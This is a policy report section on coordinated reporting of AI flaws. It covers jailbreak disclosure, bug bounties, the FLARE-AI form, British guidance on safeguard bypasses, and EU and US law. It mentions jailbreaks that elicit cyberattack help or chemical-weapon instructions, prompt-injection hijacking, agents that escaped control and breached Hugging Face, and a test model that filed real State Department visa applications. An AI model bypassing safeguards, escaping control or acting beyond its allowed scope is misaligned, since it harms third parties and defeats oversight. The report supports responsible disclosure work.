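Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) proposed a standard report and a central body to forward reports. FLARE-AI provides the standard report, but its delivery system was unfinished at launch. In their launch post of 1 July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe the site as a demo that can deliver reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

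FLARE-AI has a working connection with CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called FLARE-AI early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. These accounts include no count of the reports it has delivered and no example of a flaw that a developer fixed as a result. Several developers helped design the form, but that is weak evidence that they will use it.

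### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets Claude Fable 5, ChatGPT and Gemini to help with cyberattacks. The researcher has to report it to each company separately. Anthropic's channel for cyberattack jailbreaks requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets the researcher warn other affected companies. OpenAI's and Google's public bounties exclude jailbreaks, so the researcher has to use OpenAI's general form for reporting content and the feedback tools inside Gemini. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement and that neither tool had a way to describe a jailbreak method, so Google may receive only an example of a bad answer.

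The number of fields on the forms in the 12-form survey is a rough measure of the work involved in reporting a flaw. Anthropic's vulnerability form has at least five compulsory fields, OpenAI's content form six and Google's bounty form eight, for a total of at least 19, compared with six for FLARE-AI. The saving is proportionally smaller for a thorough report, because the three forms have between 31 and 47 fields in total, while FLARE-AI has between 17 and 30. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If a day means eight hours, three reports would take about two hours.

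On FLARE-AI, the researcher answers that no harm has occurred, that someone could misuse the flaw and that no child abuse material is involved. These answers produce a vulnerability report. The researcher selects the three models, and the form suggests their developers, CERT/CC and some incident databases as recipients. The researcher should remove any public database from the list, at least until the developers have fixed the problem. If FLARE-AI cannot yet deliver to one of the developers, the researcher has to send the file to that company directly.

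CERT/CC could help more than the shorter form does. Its staff review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also check whether other vendors' products have the same weakness, which an individual researcher rarely does. They can also agree on a publication date. Without one, a developer that fixed the weakness in a week might let the researcher publish while a competitor still needed another month.

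FLARE-AI can neither make Google treat the jailbreak as a valid bounty report nor release anyone from a contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether people who submit a jailbreak to Anthropic's or OpenAI's private bounties may tell other developers. A researcher who wants to warn all three companies should read the agreement before submitting to a private programme.

Apps built on these models add another difficulty, because a researcher may not know whose model an app uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that app vendors either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through such dependencies to future work.

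### What vendors do with reports, and which policies have changed

Both surveys show what companies say they accept, but neither measured how companies handle the reports they receive. A company's practice can be worse than its policy. The xAI bounty, for example, directs reports of problems with models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A survey of policies would still record that xAI had a channel for such reports. Practice can also be better than policy, as Cursor's repair shows.

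Piao and colleagues cite a case from before chatbots in which researchers told several vendors of commercial language software about an attack that used invisible changes to text. The researchers received little response, and most vendors did not fix the problem at the time. Repeating this exercise with many vendors would be a good way to measure how they handle reports. Researchers could send each vendor the same verified flaw and record who replied, who fixed it and how long the repair took.

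Some of the policies have also changed since the surveys. Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and Longpre and colleagues last checked the forms in January 2026. Google opened its dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. OpenAI launched its public safety bounty in March 2026, so it now pays for reports of some AI problems that it used to send to an unpaid channel. Anthropic's channel for cyberattack jailbreaks is also newer than both sets of data.

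Adobe now has a separate reward tier for AI, which pays up to $15,000 for critical flaws in certain AI products. The Edinburgh group had classified Adobe as a vendor without separate AI pricing, so either Adobe added the tier later or the group missed it.

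## Government guidance and law on testing and disclosure

Governments rarely name the tests that led them to write a rule. British guidance from September 2025 is the best-documented exception, because its publishers credit their experience judging a public contest. Most of the laws now binding developers predate the incidents of 2026, and regulators are still working out whether those laws cover a model that escapes during a test.

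### British guidance on safeguard bypasses

On 2 September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post about getting around an AI system's safeguards. They use "safeguard bypass" for jailbreaks, agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection. The post examines how much of the NCSC's toolkit for ordinary software vulnerabilities would work for AI, and gives advice on both bounty and disclosure programmes.

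Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three of the NCSC's principles for programmes that disclose safeguard bypasses. A programme needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before opening the programme. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

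A developer that skips the internal review will pay outsiders for flaws its own staff could have found in a week, and will receive many reports of the same flaws. A unique ID that lets staff find the exact conversation and model version also addresses the problem Google had in 2024, when it could not reproduce many of the reports it received about AI.

According to Rowe, the principles build on AISI's judging of the Gray Swan challenge, its evaluations of frontier safeguards, and the NCSC's own research, so experience of testing did enter public guidance. But he does not say which principles came from which sources. Judging disputed attacks would teach the value of reproducible reports, but the advice about scope could just as easily have come from decades of ordinary bug bounties.

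The two agencies also warned that triaging and managing reports could cost a lot, and the bounty closures of 2026 suggest they were right to worry. The agencies added that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

They left several questions open, including what incentives to offer, how to mitigate a reported weakness and how public a programme should be. They also asked how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models. Anthropic's scale for cyberattack jailbreaks and the FLARE-AI reporting form partly address the last two questions.

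Two bounty platforms have replied to the British government, and both would profit if more developers ran programmes. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) replies for Intigriti, where he is chief operating officer. He quotes the agencies' suggestion of a hybrid programme, in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access. He advises that developers can limit the risk by giving a public programme a narrow scope, and can use it to find researchers to invite into private ones. He concedes that there are no established benchmarks yet for the supply of AI testing skills or the demand for them, so he bases his advice on rewards mainly on experience with other software.

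In a February submission, HackerOne (2026) asked the British government to encourage red teaming, disclosure programmes, bounties and legal protection for researchers. It also wants bounties to cover discrimination and other harms that are not security flaws. Its example is Twitter's 2021 contest, but that is weak support for a standing programme because the contest was a one-off event whose finding could change little.

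### The British code and the standard built on it

Britain also has a broader code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Woolslayer and Booth report in *Aligning Global Standards* that the government asked for views in July 2024 and released the final version in January 2025, with a guide to implementing it. The code is voluntary and covers a system's whole life, including secure decommissioning. Its provisions include security testing before release and a published policy for receiving vulnerability reports.

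The government planned to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI has since issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, but a hospital buying an AI system would find it much easier to write "complies with EN 304 223" into its contract than to write its own security rules.

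Woolslayer and Booth work for HackerOne, which had urged the government to emphasise testing, red teaming and disclosure. They say the final code reflects the feedback the government received. This shows that outsiders influenced the text through a consultation, but Woolslayer and Booth do not connect any provision to a flaw that somebody found.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against attack and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already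 on the market by that date have until August 2027 to make them comply.

For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. An amending law passed in 2026 postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or later, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule.

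The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can sign or comply with the Act in another way. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model's risks and evaluations. They also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, so developers that sign the code make a more specific commitment than the Act requires.

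The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a report on 25 July would have met the code's five-day deadline, even though the attack had ended 12 days earlier. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report long after an attack without breaking the rule.

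The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to test their products regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and publish a policy for coordinated disclosure. Those duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

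A good-faith test does not trigger that deadline, because the rule requires evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw. If a bounty hunter shows that a hidden email can hijack an assistant, the company can repair the flaw without telling any authority, but it has a day to report it if a criminal then uses the same trick. The law covers an assistant that people install, along with the remote processing the assistant depends on, but generally not a chatbot that exists only as a website.

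### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

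California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe, and theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether the law required a report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the deception showed that much added risk.

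New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has added an audit requirement. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own published framework, which matters because staff overruled or dismissed a warning in several of the 2026 failures.

### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the office also asked how companies train their models. Given its new powers, it would probably have sent similar requests without those incidents.

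*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, December 2026) describes extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents AI developers in Europe, found the office very cooperative before August. The office has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. This channel could help an app maker that finds a weakness it cannot fix itself.

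The later requests have a much clearer link to the incidents. On 9 October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen convened the EU's panel of scientific experts and cited agents that had escaped their developers' control. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

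On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further set of questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission, which had learned of some cases from the press, therefore asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones took place in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, which is a problem for any law that relies on them to report it.

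Virkkunen said that requests for information are the usual first step and that an investigation could follow, though some headlines called this an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

Whether the Act applies at all is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model still under test. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

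The official's reading makes practical sense, because the exclusion gives researchers freedom on the grounds that a contained experiment endangers nobody outside, and that is no longer true after a breach. The Act's wording supports this reading less clearly. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test its agents on Hugging Face. The developers would have a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale when it escaped, and a court may have to settle the remaining questions.

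### The American response

After its June export directive on Claude Fable 5, the US government turned in the autumn to what developers must tell the authorities.

On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to put safety systems in place against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The meeting led to no movement toward new regulation, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

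Anthropic reported a new incident the following week. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

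The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill will probably comply anyway, but the statement did not define which incidents count or set a deadline for reporting them.

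At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the task force's schedule, which would run into February 2027.

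Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from recording the risks of their models, because the records might later help to prove negligence. They argue that the same fear gives companies a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's site. Such protection would encourage reporting, but it should cover the act of reporting and not the harm itself. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a breach by reporting it first.

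The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is examining the same events to determine whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that each subpoena is 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

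If a company's testers report in March that its assistant obeys hidden instructions a third of the time, and the company advertises the assistant as secure in April, the March report could become evidence of deception. This gives companies a good reason to show test results to the people who write their advertisements, but it also creates a perverse incentive to test less.

The FTC began its probe before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so the attack cannot have prompted it, but probably widened its scope.

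### Which rules cite test findings

A rule can require what a red team would recommend even if no red team influenced it. The table therefore separates official actions that refer to tests or their results from those that only address the same issues.

| Rule or action | Does it bind developers? | Link to test findings |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and AISI guidance, September 2025 | No | Builds on AISI's judging of a contest |
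| US export directive on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Followed reports of one jailbreak |
| White House demand for incident reports, October 2026 | The task force says so, but names no penalty | Followed Anthropic's disclosure of what a model did under test |
| European Commission's questions, November 2026 | Depends on the type of request | Ask about the 2026 incidents directly |
| US practices for incidents in AI training, October 2026 | No | Similar subject, and published within days of the disclosure |
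| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Similar subject only; adopted in 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for products it covers | Similar subject only; written for software in general |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | No | Drew on a public consultation |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Similar subject only; passed before the 2026 incidents |

The actions with the clearest links are mostly guidance, questions and emergency measures, which officials can issue in days or months. Legislation takes years. The statutes of 2024 and 2025 predate the incidents of 2026, and New York's law will take effect before any legislature has had much time to respond to them.

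### The legal position of outside testers

Someone who tests a model without an invitation can face legal problems under contract, computer-misuse and copyright law. The contract is the most likely problem, because a company does not need to go to court to close the account of a tester who breaks its usage policy. That threat may be enough to deter a researcher who relies on the account for other work.

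Whether testing an AI system is a crime depends largely on what the tester does. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break one of the Act's main provisions just by using access they already have for an improper purpose. This makes it hard to prosecute someone for typing a jailbreak into their own chat window, but it does not protect a tester who hijacks a stranger's assistant and reads their mail. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a study of biased answers may not count as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, has no defence for good-faith research.

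Copyright law adds another risk in the United States, where the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers sought an exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, with support from HackerOne and the Justice Department's computer crime section. The Librarian of Congress rejected it on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, who concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account bans rather than from the ban on bypassing locks.

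That reasoning was a fair reading of the copyright rule, but it left the researchers no better off. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing their accounts. Only the company, or a law aimed at its terms of service, can protect those accounts.

A company can itself remove the legal risk to researchers by offering a safe harbour. HackerOne has written a standard version for AI research, which it offers to companies and recommends to governments as a model. It argues that legal uncertainty slows responsible testing. HackerOne earns money when researchers and companies use its platform, but the argument does not depend on its motives. A shared text also saves researchers from interpreting different wording at every company.

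A company's safe harbour cannot authorise tests of systems the company does not control. If an airline's chatbot runs on a rented model, the airline's safe harbour protects a tester from legal action by the airline but not by the model's developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks either, because many developers exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that the safe harbours belong to. On its general page for security reports, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but makes no legal promise, and it leaves the detailed rules to its bounty programme.

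The EU's code of practice makes a more specific promise. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to take legal action against them for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. This protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted, not a student who finds a jailbreak by accident.

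Researchers who join a private bounty get permission to test but give up much of their freedom to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms for its weapons programme, which forbid disclosure of jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions that would let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. They also want an independent clearing house to notify every affected company at once. It would grade the severity of each flaw and set a publication date, rather than leave these decisions to the company alone.

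### OpenAI's policy for other people's software

When OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software, it keeps many of the freedoms that participants in its own bounty program give up. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities that its staff or AI agents discover in open-source and commercial software. A security engineer must review every report before it goes out, and if an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the review. A report normally explains the impact, lists the affected versions and gives steps to reproduce the problem. These requirements protect maintainers from the kind of unchecked reports that overwhelmed curl.

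OpenAI reports vulnerabilities privately and usually follows the recipient's procedure, but it generally does not take part in bug bounties. It normally waits for the owner's consent before publishing. It sets no fixed deadline, whereas many security researchers publish after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. Volunteer maintainers may welcome the extra time, but vendors that ignore reports face less pressure to fix the problem.

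OpenAI may publish a flaw in someone else's software without the owner's consent if attackers are already using it, if the owner cannot be reached or has not acted diligently, if the law requires it, or if OpenAI considers disclosure essential to protect itself, its users or the public. It may also warn government agencies and other bodies that handle vulnerabilities. The terms of its biology bounty, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, give researchers no such exceptions. The danger of publishing a biology jailbreak justifies keeping the prompts secret, but it does not explain why a researcher should need permission to warn a government when OpenAI lets itself do so about anyone else's software.

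The policy was written for software and does not mention jailbreaks. If OpenAI's testers find a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, the policy gives no clear instruction to tell the competitor. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy and states that nobody may rely on it, so a maintainer who objects to an early publication could not enforce the policy.
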